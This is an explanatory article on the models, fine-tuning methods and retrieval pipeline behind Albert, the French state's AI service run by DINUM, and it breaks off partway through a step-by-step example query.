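# The models, fine-tuning and retrieval system behind Albert, the French state's AI service

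## What Albert is and how its parts fit together

Albert is the name France's interministerial digital directorate, DINUM (*direction interministérielle du numérique*), has used since 2023 for the generative AI it develops for public servants. It began as a family of language models and an assistant for staff at public service counters. Today the name mainly refers to Albert API, a shared service through which the administration's software calls a selection of AI models. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another, so it is developers who work with Albert API directly. Other civil servants use it through the tools those developers build. Citizens encounter it only indirectly, for instance when an adviser at a counter uses such a tool to look up their rights.

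### DINUM and Etalab

DINUM draws up the state's digital strategy and runs services that ministries share, including the FranceConnect login, the open data portal data.gouv.fr and Tchap, a messaging application for civil servants. The *Décret n° 2019-1088 du 25 octobre 2019* (2019), published in the Journal officiel, defined its missions. It is a small body that answers jointly to the Prime Minister and the minister for public action and accounts. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026) records Stéphanie Schaer, then DINUM's director, telling a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that it had 250 staff and a budget of about 55 million euros. Schaer put the state's yearly digital spending at 4.2 billion euros, and ministries do their own buying.

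Etalab, the DINUM department that coordinates open data policy, joined one of DINUM's predecessors in 2015, according to Wikipedia's *DINUM*. It was still listed as a department on DINUM's organisation chart of August 2024 (DINUM, 2024). Its Datalab team built the first Albert models and the software around them, as the developers explain in Etalab's *Albert*, the undated description that accompanied their code. A separate DINUM department for AI in the state now builds and operates the shared generative AI services, according to Département IAE's *Le département Intelligence Artificielle dans l'État (IAE)*, a page of technical documentation as it stood in November 2026.

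### Why DINUM began in 2023

DINUM launched a new roadmap on 1 June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release. It committed DINUM to shared tools, most of them built on free software, to keep the state in control of its information systems. The reorganisation that followed brought in data scientists, according to DINUM's annual report for 2023. In July DINUM opened ALLiaNCE, an incubator for AI projects in the administration.

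The government presented Albert in a press release of 12 December 2023, DINUM's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). DINUM was building the tool "by and for public servants", with visible sources and easy access for every administration. It was to go first to volunteer advisers in France services, a network of counters where residents get help with paperwork. The release also covers a separate trial run by another directorate, the DITP (for public transformation). Since October, about 1,000 volunteer civil servants had used generative AI to draft replies to comments that users of public services leave online. After two months, the government reported that the average time to reply had fallen from seven days to three and that 70% of the staff felt positive about the tool, but these figures do not concern Albert.

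The release also calls Albert "sovereign", a word that French officials use often and rather loosely. Schaer gave the inquiry two practical tests for sovereignty. The state should be able to keep its data out of reach of foreign laws that apply abroad, and to replace any component of its systems. For AI, both tests favour models that the state can run on servers it chooses, behind software that lets it swap one model for another. Albert's later design closely fits that description.

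Two further reasons have gained weight since. The first is cost. The OECD's *Albert API* (2026), an entry in a register of government AI policies, describes administrations that ran parallel AI projects and paid several times for similar things, when computing resources were already expensive. The second is unsupervised use of consumer chatbots. Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), writing for three state inspectorates, put it at up to 40% of public employees, which is an upper bound and not a measurement. In May 2026 David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, argued before the same parliamentary inquiry that civil servants use these tools because they work, so the state loses unless it offers something of similar quality (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026).

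### What has carried the name

Etalab originally described Albert as a set of language models and a service that queries them with the help of a knowledge base. Etalab made the models by further training existing Llama and Mistral models, and published them on the platform Hugging Face under the organisation name AgentPublic. In 2024, people who wrote about "the Albert model" usually meant one of these.

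The assistant for France services advisers is an application built on top of a model. DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists it as "Albert MFS" (for *maisons France services*), one of eight AI products that ALLiaNCE supported that year. ALLiaNCE invested 1.2 million euros in total that year. Etalab also published a chatbot for Tchap under the Albert name.

Albert Conversation was a general chat interface for public servants, with no particular tie to France services. It sent each message to a model running elsewhere. The state's catalogue of public code lists Etalab's *albert-conversation* (2025) as a fork, or separately developed copy, of the open-source program Open WebUI. The repository is now archived, so it can be read but not changed. The catalogue gives no reason, but the interface was probably replaced by the Assistant, another chat tool, which DINUM runs on models from the French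 company Mistral AI and which does not carry the Albert name. The last change to Albert Conversation's code came four months into the Assistant's trial.

Albert API is DINUM's own installation of OpenGateLLM, open-source gateway software that the French state develops, according to DINUM's *Albert API*, an undated web page as it stood on 28 September 2026. A gateway gives many models a single address. An application sends its request there, names the model it wants, and gets the answer back in the standard format that OpenAI established for its own API. Developers can therefore connect software written for OpenAI's models with few changes. Through the same address they can also search documents or extract text from scanned pages. Some of the state's office tools, such as the videoconferencing application Visio and the text editor Docs, already call Albert API, so civil servants may use it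 there without seeing its name.

On the same page, DINUM reports more than 70 public projects and more than 100,000 requests a week, or about one every six seconds. That is a modest load for a service open to the whole state, though the figures may be older than the date the page was online. DINUM was still finalising a security-accredited version for the state's internal data.

### Timeline to December 2026

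- **June–July 2023.** DINUM launches its roadmap and opens the ALLiaNCE incubator.
- **12 December 2023.** The government announces Albert.
- **2024.** DINUM opens Albert API to administrations. Its annual report gives only the year; Wikipedia dates the launch to July.
- **13 January 2025.** Etalab creates the repository of Albert Conversation.
- **December 2025.** DINUM begins a trial of the Assistant with 10,000 licences, which runs until June 2026, according to DITP (2026), whose behavioural science team evaluated it.
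- **March 2026.** Administrations gain access to the wider set of shared generative AI services to which Albert API belongs. The date comes from a law firm's newsletter, Lexing's *Lettre JTDIA* (2026), and is less certain than the others.
- **8 April 2026.** Etalab makes its last change to Albert Conversation. By 19 May the catalogue lists the repository as archived.
- **May 2026.** Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announces that DINUM will become an authority called Ariane. A press review from the finance ministry, economie.gouv.fr (2026), includes an article on the reorganisation dated 6 May.
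- **16 June 2026.** The government begins to extend several AI tools to all state employees, as Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reported with an interview with Amiel.
- **June 2026.** Walter Arnaud, until then a deputy director at the defence procurement agency, takes over DINUM, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Refonte au plus haut niveau de la DSI de l'Etat*.
- **26 November 2026.** The government issues the decree that creates Ariane.
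- **1 January 2027.** Ariane is due to replace DINUM.

### From DINUM to Ariane

On 20 May, Amiel said that DINUM would become the architect of the state's technical base, including cloud and AI, while the DITP would take charge of digital procedures for the public. The chair of the parliamentary inquiry had expected the two bodies to merge. Amiel's plan has since become law. The best official confirmation is DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), a set of rules on AI in software development dated 3 December 2026. In it, DINUM states that Ariane will succeed it on 1 January 2027 and that all references to DINUM will then mean Ariane. DINUM therefore still exists and runs Albert in early December 2026.

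Ariane's new power to impose shared tools matters more for Albert than the change of name. *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026), an article by the consultancy SFEIR, describes this power and quotes the decree. Ariane's director draws up a list of shared infrastructure and services, and state services must use what is on it for the needs it covers. A ministry can ask for a temporary exemption if the shared tool doesn't meet its requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. So if Albert API went on the list, a ministry could not keep a rival gateway merely because its developers preferred it. The list did not yet exist on 28 November, and it is not known whether Albert API will be on it.

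Requiring people to use the shared tools also makes sense only if those tools are good enough. In the December doctrine, DINUM declines to ban commercial coding assistants outright because the state has no equivalent shared service and a ban would drive developers to use the assistants in secret.

### Tokens, parameters and open weights

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to calculate how likely each *token*, or piece of text, is to come next. It adds one token, repeats the calculation on the longer text, and continues until the answer is complete. A short, common word is often a single token, while a long administrative term may be split into several. Every model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, which restricts how much of an official text an application can include with a question.

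A *parameter* is one of the numbers that the calculation uses. Training adjusts these numbers over a very large amount of text until the predictions improve. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name stands for eight billion. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on one server graphics card. A model of 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes, more than many such cards can each hold.

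An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, users can download and run on their own servers under its licence. This is a looser standard than full open source, because the publisher may keep the training data secret and the licence may restrict some uses. Open weights still have large practical benefits for an administration, which can keep questions about residents' files on servers it has chosen, decide whether its copy of the model changes, and train the model further. With a proprietary model, it depends on the supplier for all of this. Albert API can provide access to both kinds of model.

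### Training the model or handing it the text

A general model is trained on a great deal of text about French administration, but its information about any particular rule is patchy and stops at the date its training data ends. Fine-tuning and retrieval are two ways to improve on this.

*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the task, such as several thousand administrative questions with good answers. This changes the parameters so that the model tends to produce answers of that kind without extra instructions. Fine-tuning works well for form, such as the tone of an official reply or the order in which it gives information, but less well for facts. If the government raises the income ceiling for a benefit on 1 January, the developers must prepare new examples and train the model again, because the old ceiling is encoded across many parameters and there is no single entry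 to correct. The model also cannot provide the source text for a figure.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives the model relevant passages along with the question, without changing the model itself. Software finds the passages by searching a collection of official texts. When a figure in those texts changes, someone replaces the page that contains it, and the next answer can use the new figure. The application can also show which page it used. The search becomes the weak point. If it returns the wrong passage, even a good model will produce a fluent answer to a slightly different question. The model can also misstate the content of the right passage. Each request is longer too, so it takes more time and computing power.

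Etalab at first combined the two methods. Its retrieval service supplied the fine-tuned Albert models with passages from the knowledge base. DINUM has since kept the retrieval but switched to models that it does not modify.

### The path of one question

Suppose a resident at a France services counter has lost an identity card and wants to know what to bring to replace it. The adviser types the question into an application, which sends it to the gateway, Albert API. The gateway checks that the application has permission, then searches short passages from service-public.fr, the state's information site on rights and procedures, and from other official sources. It returns the few passages closest in meaning to the question. The application combines them with the question and an instruction to rely on them, then sends everything through the gateway to a language model, which generates an answer.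 The application displays the answer with links to the source pages, which the adviser can check before telling the resident what to bring.

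## The fine-tuned models published under AgentPublic

Albert's first version used a language model that Etalab had fine-tuned itself. DINUM shares its AgentPublic page on Hugging Face with other French administrations. In May 2025, the page listed 19 models and 8 datasets. The table shows the main language models, with Hugging Face's count of downloads over the preceding month.

| Repository | Base model | Purpose | Monthly downloads |
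|---|---|---|---|
| guillaumetell-7b | OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | Answers with sources | 77 |
| albertlight-7b | Llama 2 13B | Conversation | 30 |
| fabrique-reference-2 | Not stated | Replies to user reviews | 9 |
| llama3-instruct-8b | Llama 3 8B | Not stated | 26 |
| llama3-instruct-guillaumetell | Llama 3 | Apparently as Guillaume Tell | 10 |
| albert-spp-8b | Llama 3 8B | Replies to user reviews | 9 |
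| LlaMAndement-13b | Llama 2 13B | Summaries of amendments | about 4,990 |

By far the most downloaded of these, LLaMandement, is the tax administration's model and not DINUM's.

### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. That takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training software keeps extra numbers for each weight it may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

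W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add the two. The number r is the *rank*, and α sets the strength of the correction. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

W has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many, but the correction can combine only 16 patterns, however many examples the developers use. According to Unsloth's *LoRA Parameters Encyclopedia*, documentation from a maker of fine-tuning software, a higher rank retains more information but requires more computation, while a very low one can hurt performance.

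Etalab chose a higher rank than in this example, with r set to 64 and α to 16 in the training script published with AgentPublic's *guillaumetell-7b*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore gets 524,288 new weights, and the software multiplies the correction by a quarter. Etalab applied the correction only to each layer's query matrix and value matrix, which help determine how much each earlier token matters to the current one and what it contributes. The model has 32 layers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, and its value matrices are smaller, at 4,096 × 1,024. That makes about 27.3 million trained weights, or less than 0.4% of the model.

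### 4-bit quantisation

Etalab also saved memory by quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely. Each weight takes up 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so it can have only 16 different values. The software divides each matrix into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Etalab used the NF4 format, which places more of these values near zero, where most weights lie. This shrinks a model of 7 billion parameters from about 14.5 gigabytes to about 4, small enough to train on a modest graphics card.

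Etalab trained Guillaume Tell on a 4-bit base, but the LoRA matrices stayed at higher precision. At the end of the script, the software adds the correction to a 16-bit copy of the original weights and saves the result as an ordinary full-size model, which is the version Etalab published.

### Guillaume Tell

Guillaume Tell, from January 2024, is the best documented of DINUM's models. Etalab built it on OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that the developer Teknium had trained to follow instructions. A comment in the training script recommends a low learning rate, meaning small adjustments at each step, because this base already performed well in French.

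Guillaumetell-7b was designed to answer questions from supplied passages and to show which passages it used. Its one-sentence summary, repeated in *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b AWQ*, a 4-bit copy by the Hugging Face user solidrust, presents it as offering "traçabilité des sources et explicabilité" (traceable sources and explainability). Etalab trained it on 3,880 synthetic (software-generated) RAG instructions and 5,000 conversational ones based on service-public.fr, according to *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b* (2024), a summary of the model by the hosting company Featherless.

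Each request combined the question with five sources in ChatML, a standard layout that marks where each participant's turn begins and ends. Etalab capped the training examples at 4,096 tokens, so the five sources had to average fewer than about 800 tokens each to leave room for the question and answer. Along with the model weights, AgentPublic published a template for this prompt, demonstration scripts and a 13-megabyte file of reference texts so that outside developers could try the whole setup.

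The training script also indicates that the model learned to cite from example answers that already contained references to the supplied passages. Each example is a complete conversation whose text the model is trained to predict token by token, and the script has no separate reward for a correct citation. This is a reasonable way to teach a format, but a wrong reference in the right place differs from a correct one by only a few tokens. No step in the training checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence, so an adviser would still have to open the source to check.

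According to the Featherless summary, Guillaume Tell was for public servants who needed a first-level answer to an administrative question, and it worked only in French. The developers had tested it only with five fixed sources, so an application that supplied two passages, or ten, would have relied on untested behaviour.

### Albert Light and the Llama 3 versions

Albert Light is a conversational model based on Llama 2 13B, according to AgentPublic's organisation card. The "7b" in its repository name, *albertlight-7b*, is a mistake, since Hugging Face counts 13 billion parameters in the weight files. On the model's own card, AgentPublic filled in only the licence, the language and the type of task, and left out what Etalab had trained the model on.

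AgentPublic also labels Albert Light as Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, which is doubtful. The label suits Guillaume Tell, because Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under the same terms. But Albert Light is based on Llama, and Meta's own licence for Llama restricts some uses and also covers derived models, so the Apache label is at best incomplete.

Etalab later moved to Llama 3. Judging by its name, llama3-instruct-guillaumetell was an attempt to give the newer model the same skill as Guillaume Tell. Fine-tuning applies only to the weights it was trained on, so the developers have to train and test again each time a better base model appears. With retrieval, they can replace the model and keep the document collection.

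### Models for Services Publics+

The 2023 trial of AI-drafted replies took place in Services Publics+, a DITP programme. On its website, people describe their experience with a public service, and the administration concerned replies. By February 2025, users had left more than 95,000 reviews of 40 services.

Etalab fine-tuned several models for these replies. The card of AgentPublic's *fabrique-reference-2* describes three modes:

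- **Simple mode** drafts a reply from the user's account, ideally with some points and links that the civil servant supplies. It corresponds to an earlier Etalab model, fabrique-miaou.
- **Experience mode** first searches for similar accounts about the same institution and adds the replies they received to the prompt.
- **Expert mode** takes an existing draft and enriches it with information from official reference texts, marking the sources with tags like those on Wikipedia.

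The developers intended the modes to work in sequence. A civil servant would first get a draft in the usual style of Services Publics+, then run expert mode to add references. The developers expected experience mode to prevent most invented links and contact details if similar replies already existed. This is plausible because the model can copy a telephone number from an earlier reply instead of making one up, although that number may be out of date. The card has no test results to support the expectation.

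The Llama 3 successor is AgentPublic's *albert-spp-8b* ("SPP" stands for Services Publics+), which Etalab uploaded around January 2025. AgentPublic labels it Apache 2.0 as well, although its repository includes a separate licence and use policy. The accompanying code repository, Etalab's *albert-spp*, dates from September 2024. Etalab last changed it in April 2025 and has since archived it.

### Who produced the Services Publics+ results?

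The government's figures for AI on Services Publics+ are good, but the improvement may not be due to Albert. According to DITP's *L’intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025), a press release of 7 February, the average reply time fell from 19 days to 3. It also reports that 68% of users found replies written with AI useful, against 57% for replies written without it, and that 75% of civil servants found the tool helpful.

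The DITP does not name the model but writes that the tool had been in use since late 2023. This rules out albert-spp-8b as the original model, because even its code repository was created almost a year later. DINUM's launch announcement, *Stanislas Guerini expérimente l’intelligence artificielle générative dans les services publics* (2023), also suggests that the original model was not Albert. According to the announcement, when the trial began on 5 October 2023, the volunteers were about to receive an unnamed AI tool, while the state had only begun work on its own "sovereign" open-source model. Two months later, DINUM still described Albert as a project it was developing in parallel.

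The trial may well have started on a commercial model. One of the fabrique models could have replaced it later, since Etalab made them for this task. The model card for AgentPublic's *Faust* (2023), another early model built on Mistral, is dated 6 November 2023, so Etalab was publishing fine-tuned models within weeks of the launch. But there is no public evidence that any of them produced the fall from 19 days to 3, and it would be wrong to cite it as a result of Albert.

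The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The government's first figures, from December 2023, had a starting point of 7 days, not 19. The two figures may cover different services or periods, but neither release explains the difference. The comparison of user ratings was also not controlled, because civil servants chose when to use the tool. In that first trial, they used AI for about half of the replies in the participating services. If they used it mainly for simple complaints, those replies would probably have scored better anyway.

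### LLaMandement

LLaMandement summarises amendments to bills. The tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques, developed it with help from the government's legal information directorate and DINUM. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes the work and lists two DINUM employees among its 28 authors. The model is included here mainly because it has a published evaluation, and DINUM's own models have none comparable.

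Members of the French parliament can table thousands of amendments to one bill, averaging about two pages each. For each amendment, civil servants must find the right department, look for similar earlier texts and write a neutral summary for the minister's briefing. The team used a language model only for the summary. For the 2024 finance bill, simple keyword rules assigned 94% of some 5,400 amendments to departments in under ten minutes, and approximate text matching found earlier counterparts for about a sixth of them.

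For training, the team collected 15,397 amendments to bills from 2023 with the summaries officials had written, then removed those whose summary was missing or poor. It fine-tuned Llama 2 in two sizes, 7B and 13B, with the same rank and α as Guillaume Tell. In the 13B version, it trained about 50 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

Ten experienced tax drafters then rated summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written them. The team converted the ratings to a score out of 20:

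| Author of the summary | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafters | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, without examples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5, an older multilingual model | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| T5, an older model | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The order of the top five is not reliable, because the test used only 30 amendments and the ratings varied widely. All five clearly did far better than the older models, and a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters came close to an unmodified one five times its size. This was useful because the smaller model is much cheaper to run on thousands of amendments.

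But the table also contains evidence against fine-tuning. The unmodified 70B model scored 1.6 points higher when the prompt included a few examples and some instructions on style. This method requires no training, and the typical prompt that Gesnouin and colleagues print has only seven sample summaries, which an official could write in an afternoon. They give no score for an unmodified 13B model, so we can't tell how much of LLaMandement's performance came from the fine-tuning.

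The team also tested for bias, using English prompts because it found few suitable French datasets. In response to prompts about right-wing ideologies, 0.59% of LLaMandement 13B's output contained hurtful language, compared with 0.21% for left-wing ones. For the unmodified 13B model, the figures were 0.34% and 0.18%. The team considers these differences minor, and they are small, but the gap widened from 0.16 to 0.38 percentage points after fine-tuning. A tool for summarising rival parties' amendments should be tested in French.

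### Retrieval against fine-tuning

The French paper *Derby LLM* (Bouvard, Ciancone and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods directly. The researchers trained one copy of an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B on the text of each of two public websites, those of the Drôme department and the engineering school Télécom Saint-Étienne. For the other method, they left the model unchanged and gave it the ten passages closest to each question. Three people then compared the answers to 180 questions without knowing which method had produced them.

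They preferred the retrieval answer 67% of the time and the fine-tuned model's less than 4% of the time. In 23% of cases they found neither satisfactory. The automatic scores help explain why. Both methods produced answers that addressed the question, with relevance scores of 0.79 to 0.81 for retrieval and 0.68 to 0.74 for fine-tuning. They differed much more in faithfulness, the share of names, numbers and addresses in an answer that also appeared in the correct source passage. Retrieval scored 0.56 on the Drôme questions and 0.66 on the school's, while fine-tuning scored 0.23 and 0.37.

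When asked about the Cartoucherie, a former munitions factory in the Drôme that now houses animation studios, the fine-tuned model described a peat-extraction site and added a broken link. It had learned the website's style, including the link at the end, but not the facts, many of which appeared only once in the training text. More passes over the text might have helped the model learn them, but it began to produce nonsense when the researchers trained it too intensively.

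The result should be discounted somewhat because three of the four authors work for Wikit, which sells the retrieval product they used, and because they wrote each question from a single passage, which suits a system that searches for passages. But a margin of 67 to 4 is too large for these factors to explain easily. Single-passage questions also reflect administrative information, where a fact typically appears once on a website.

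Etalab fine-tuned Guillaume Tell to use and cite passages, not to memorise them, so the experiment does not show that the model was a bad idea. There is less evidence on whether fine-tuning helps with using passages. Bouvard and colleagues cite earlier tests on general-knowledge questions in English, in which several models did better with retrieval alone than with retrieval and fine-tuning combined. With 4-bit LoRA, the method Etalab used, they also measured a prediction error ten times as high on average as with full fine-tuning. That matters if the aim is to absorb a text, but probably much less if it is to learn a format. A direct test would have compared Guillaume Tell with unmodified OpenHermes 2.5 on the same five passages.

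### Classifiers and datasets

AgentPublic also has smaller models that classify text rather than generate it. One of them, camembert-base-toxic-fr-user-prompts, detects toxic messages from users in French. It is based on CamemBERT, a French language model from the research institute Inria. In May 2025 it had roughly 1,090 monthly downloads, 14 times as many as Guillaume Tell. Another classifier, chatrag-deberta, seems from its name to have supported the retrieval chatbot.

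The piaf dataset contains about 3,840 French questions and answers for training and testing. MCQ-eval is for multiple-choice evaluation, and sp_questions_corpus collects questions on service-public.fr. The larger collections of official texts are used for retrieval and are forerunners of MEDIATECH, DINUM's current pipeline for public data.

### Which models DINUM still maintains

In May 2025, AgentPublic's organisation card listed four models as up to date: Guillaume Tell, Albert Light and the two versions of LLaMandement. It described all others on the page as "no longer kept up to date". Read literally, that includes fabrique-reference-2, both Llama 3 versions and albert-spp-8b, although the list may predate albert-spp-8b. AgentPublic gave no reason for dropping any of these models.

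The label "up to date" is not very reliable either. In June 2026, AgentPublic still listed Albert Light in a collection of 14 items that it describes as the current models of the Albert family, excluding archived ones. Albert Light's base model, Llama 2, was almost three years old by then. The label was probably still there because nobody had edited the page.

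## How Albert retrieves passages from official sources

DINUM could stop updating its fine-tuned models because any language model can work from passages supplied with the question. MEDIATECH, an open-source pipeline (a set of programs that run one after another), prepares those passages. Etalab created the pipeline's code repository in March 2025. As of April 2026, the last change listed in the state's catalogue of public code was on 26 January.

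### Collecting the official texts

According to Etalab's *MEDIATECH* (2025), the documentation that accompanies the code, the pipeline downloads public data, cuts it into chunks, computes an embedding for each chunk and saves everything in a PostgreSQL database. The pgvector extension lets PostgreSQL store and compare embeddings. The pipeline then exports the tables as Parquet files, a compact format for large tables, and uploads them to AgentPublic's page on Hugging Face, where other developers can download the finished chunks without running the pipeline themselves.

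The fiches on service-public.fr matter most to a counter adviser. DILA, the Prime Minister's department for legal and administrative information, runs the site, which had 675 million visits in 2024. DILA's director, Anne Duclos-Grisier, told a hearing in February 2025 that there were about 3,000 fiches, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France* (2025). DILA's undated press sheet, *Service-public.gouv.fr*, gives about 3,500. The state publishes the fiches as open data on data.gouv.fr, according to Service Public's *Availability of data*, so MEDIATECH doesn't have to extract the text from web pages.

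Other collections cover labour ministry pages, consolidated legislation, files on the passage of bills, a directory of state administrations, the data.gouv.fr catalogue and the decisions of the CNIL, the data protection authority.

Airflow, a scheduling program, can run the whole pipeline automatically. Etalab's documentation gives every Friday at 19:00 as an example, but installers can choose another schedule or none, so this isn't firm evidence that DINUM updates the data weekly. Airflow can also post a message to a Tchap room when a job fails. Without this alert, a broken download could leave old texts in place for weeks before anyone noticed.

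The code is under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. The prepared datasets are under Etalab's Open Licence, which also allows commercial use but requires reusers to name the source and the date of its last update.

### Cutting texts into chunks

A fiche may cover adults, children, people living abroad and several kinds of loss or theft. One embedding for the whole page would mix all these cases, and the model would have to process the whole page to find one sentence. Very short passages lose their context, so a sentence such as "the fee does not apply in this case" means little alone.

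MEDIATECH mostly uses a text splitter from LangChain, a library for building language model applications. The splitter cuts between paragraphs where it can, and inside them only when a piece is still too long. The settings below come from the dataset cards: *Travail Emploi website Dataset (French Minister of Labor and Employment)* as it stood in June 2025, MediaTech's *CNIL Deliberations Dataset*, MediaTech's *French Consolidated Legislation Dataset (LEGI)*, *Data.gouv.fr Datasets Catalog* and AgentPublic's card for the state directory.

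| Collection | Rows | Maximum length of text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ministry pages | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,500 characters | 20 characters |
| CNIL decisions | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,500 characters | 200 characters |
| Legislation | At least 1 million | 1,024 tokens | None |
| data.gouv.fr catalogue | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 1,000 characters | None |
| State directory | 1,000 to 10,000 | Whole entry | None |

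The service-public.fr fiches probably have the same settings as the labour ministry pages. The developers built the two datasets at the same time and intended to put them in one searchable collection, according to the labour ministry card.

In French, 1,500 characters is roughly 250 words. With overlap, each chunk repeats the end of the previous one, so a sentence near the cut is more likely to appear whole in one chunk. An overlap of 20 characters is only three or four words, which is too short to help much, while the CNIL's 200 characters can hold a full sentence. But overlap makes it harder to reassemble the original document, and MEDIATECH's tutorial for doing so works only with datasets that have no overlap.

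For the data.gouv.fr catalogue, MEDIATECH keeps only the beginning of each dataset's description. This is enough to find a dataset by subject, but a search will miss details near the end of a long description. MEDIATECH also leaves out datasets whose description is shorter than 100 characters.

### The fields stored with each chunk

Each row of the labour ministry dataset contains a passage, its position on the page, the headings above it, and the page's title, introduction, date and web address. An application needs the address to link to the source, and can use the position to fetch the passage before or after.

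MEDIATECH stores each passage twice, once as it appeared on the page and once with the title, headings and introduction in front of it. The embedding uses the longer version, so a paragraph that begins "In case of theft" can turn up in a search for "stolen identity card" even if it never mentions the card. For legislation, *legi* adds the full title of the law, the article number and the subheadings.

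The CNIL dataset also has a hash for each chunk, which is a short code computed from the chunk's text. The code changes if any word changes, so a developer who downloads a new version can compare the codes and replace only the chunks that have changed.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

MEDIATECH computes its embeddings with bge-m3, an open-weight model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The model has 568 million parameters, can process 8,192 tokens at once and produces up to 1,024 numbers for each text, according to *Modèles disponibles*, DINUM's catalogue of Albert API models, as it stood in October 2026. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so "I lost my ID" can match a passage headed "Loss of a national identity card" despite having few words in common with it.

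To compare a question with a passage, the software treats each embedding as an arrow and measures the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

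Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the question's was (0.6, 0.8, 0). One passage has (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so only the multiplication matters:

- First passage: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Second passage: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

The search ranks the first passage higher. With bge-m3, it works the same way but uses 1,024 numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could name.

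Embeddings need little storage. At 4 bytes per number, each one takes up 4,096 bytes, so a million chunks of legislation need about 4.1 gigabytes. The files on Hugging Face store the numbers as text, which takes roughly three times as much space before compression. Developers must convert the text back to numbers before searching.

Changing the embedding model takes more work. Two models' embeddings are not comparable even if they have the same length, so DINUM would have to process every chunk again. Albert API accepts both the name bge-m3 and the general name "openweight-embeddings", which currently refers to the same model. If DINUM gave the general name to a newer model, an application that used it would compare questions embedded by the new model with passages embedded by the old one, and its results would make no sense.

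### Keyword and hybrid search

Semantic search, which compares embeddings to match texts by meaning, is weaker on exact references. An embedding model produces similar embeddings for two article numbers that differ by one digit, even though the articles may concern quite different rules. In November 2026, Albert API's technical reference page *Search* listed three methods: semantic search, which is the default; lexical search, which looks for the words themselves; and hybrid search, which combines the two.

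Hybrid search combines the semantic and keyword results by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each passage's rank in the two lists. Cosine and keyword scores have different scales, so adding them directly would be arbitrary. A passage receives 1/(k + rank) from each list, and the two values are added. Albert API sets k to 60 unless the developer changes it. A passage that ranks first by meaning but thirtieth by keywords gets 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.028. One that ranks fifth in both lists gets 2/65, or about 0.031, so it places higher. A smaller k gives more weight to the top ranks.

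A search returns 10 chunks by default and 100 at most. Developers can restrict the search to certain documents or filter by metadata, for instance to search only one source. Albert API allows at most 10 metadata fields per chunk, so a developer who loads the data.gouv.fr catalogue, which has 40 columns, must choose which columns to keep.

Developers can also set a minimum cosine score, but only for semantic search. The default is zero, so a search with the default settings will usually return ten passages even if the collection contains nothing on the subject. The model then receives ten irrelevant passages with an instruction to rely on them.

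### Reranking

The embedding model converts each passage into 1,024 numbers before anyone has asked a question, so the same numbers have to serve every possible question. A reranker reads the question and the passage together and can check whether the passage answers the question. This takes much longer, because the model has to run again for each pair. DINUM's Albert API guide for developers, *Reranking*, therefore recommends searching broadly first, then reranking the results, then generating the answer from the best ones.

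DINUM's example pairs a question about the capital of France with three sentences: Paris is the capital, a croissant is a pastry, and Lyon is a French city. The sentence about Lyon is on a related subject but doesn't answer the question. Administrative texts contain many passages like this, and they are the main reason to use a reranker.

Albert API's standard reranker is bge-reranker-v2-m3, which is related to bge-m3 and the same size. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, but its developers fine-tuned it on texts of up to 1,024, so its scores are less reliable for longer passages, even though these don't cause an error. Albert API's guidance to developers is therefore to keep chunks within 1,024 tokens.

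The labour ministry chunks are well below the limit, at perhaps 400 tokens. The longest chunks of legislation reach exactly 1,024, and go slightly over once MEDIATECH adds the title and article number. For files on the passage of bills, *dole* allows chunks of 8,000 characters with an overlap of 400. A chunk of that size is probably close to 2,000 tokens, so a developer who wants to rerank these files should split them again first.

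### One question from start to finish

Suppose the adviser at the France services counter now asks whether the resident has to pay to replace the lost identity card. Suppose also that the fiche describes replacement as free for people who hand in the old card, and gives a fee for everyone else. A well-built application would work like this:

1. The application sends the question to Albert API, where bge-m3 turns it into 1,024 numbers.
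2. A hybrid search returns 50 chunks. Among them are passages on lost identity cards, stolen cards, lost passports and ordinary renewals.
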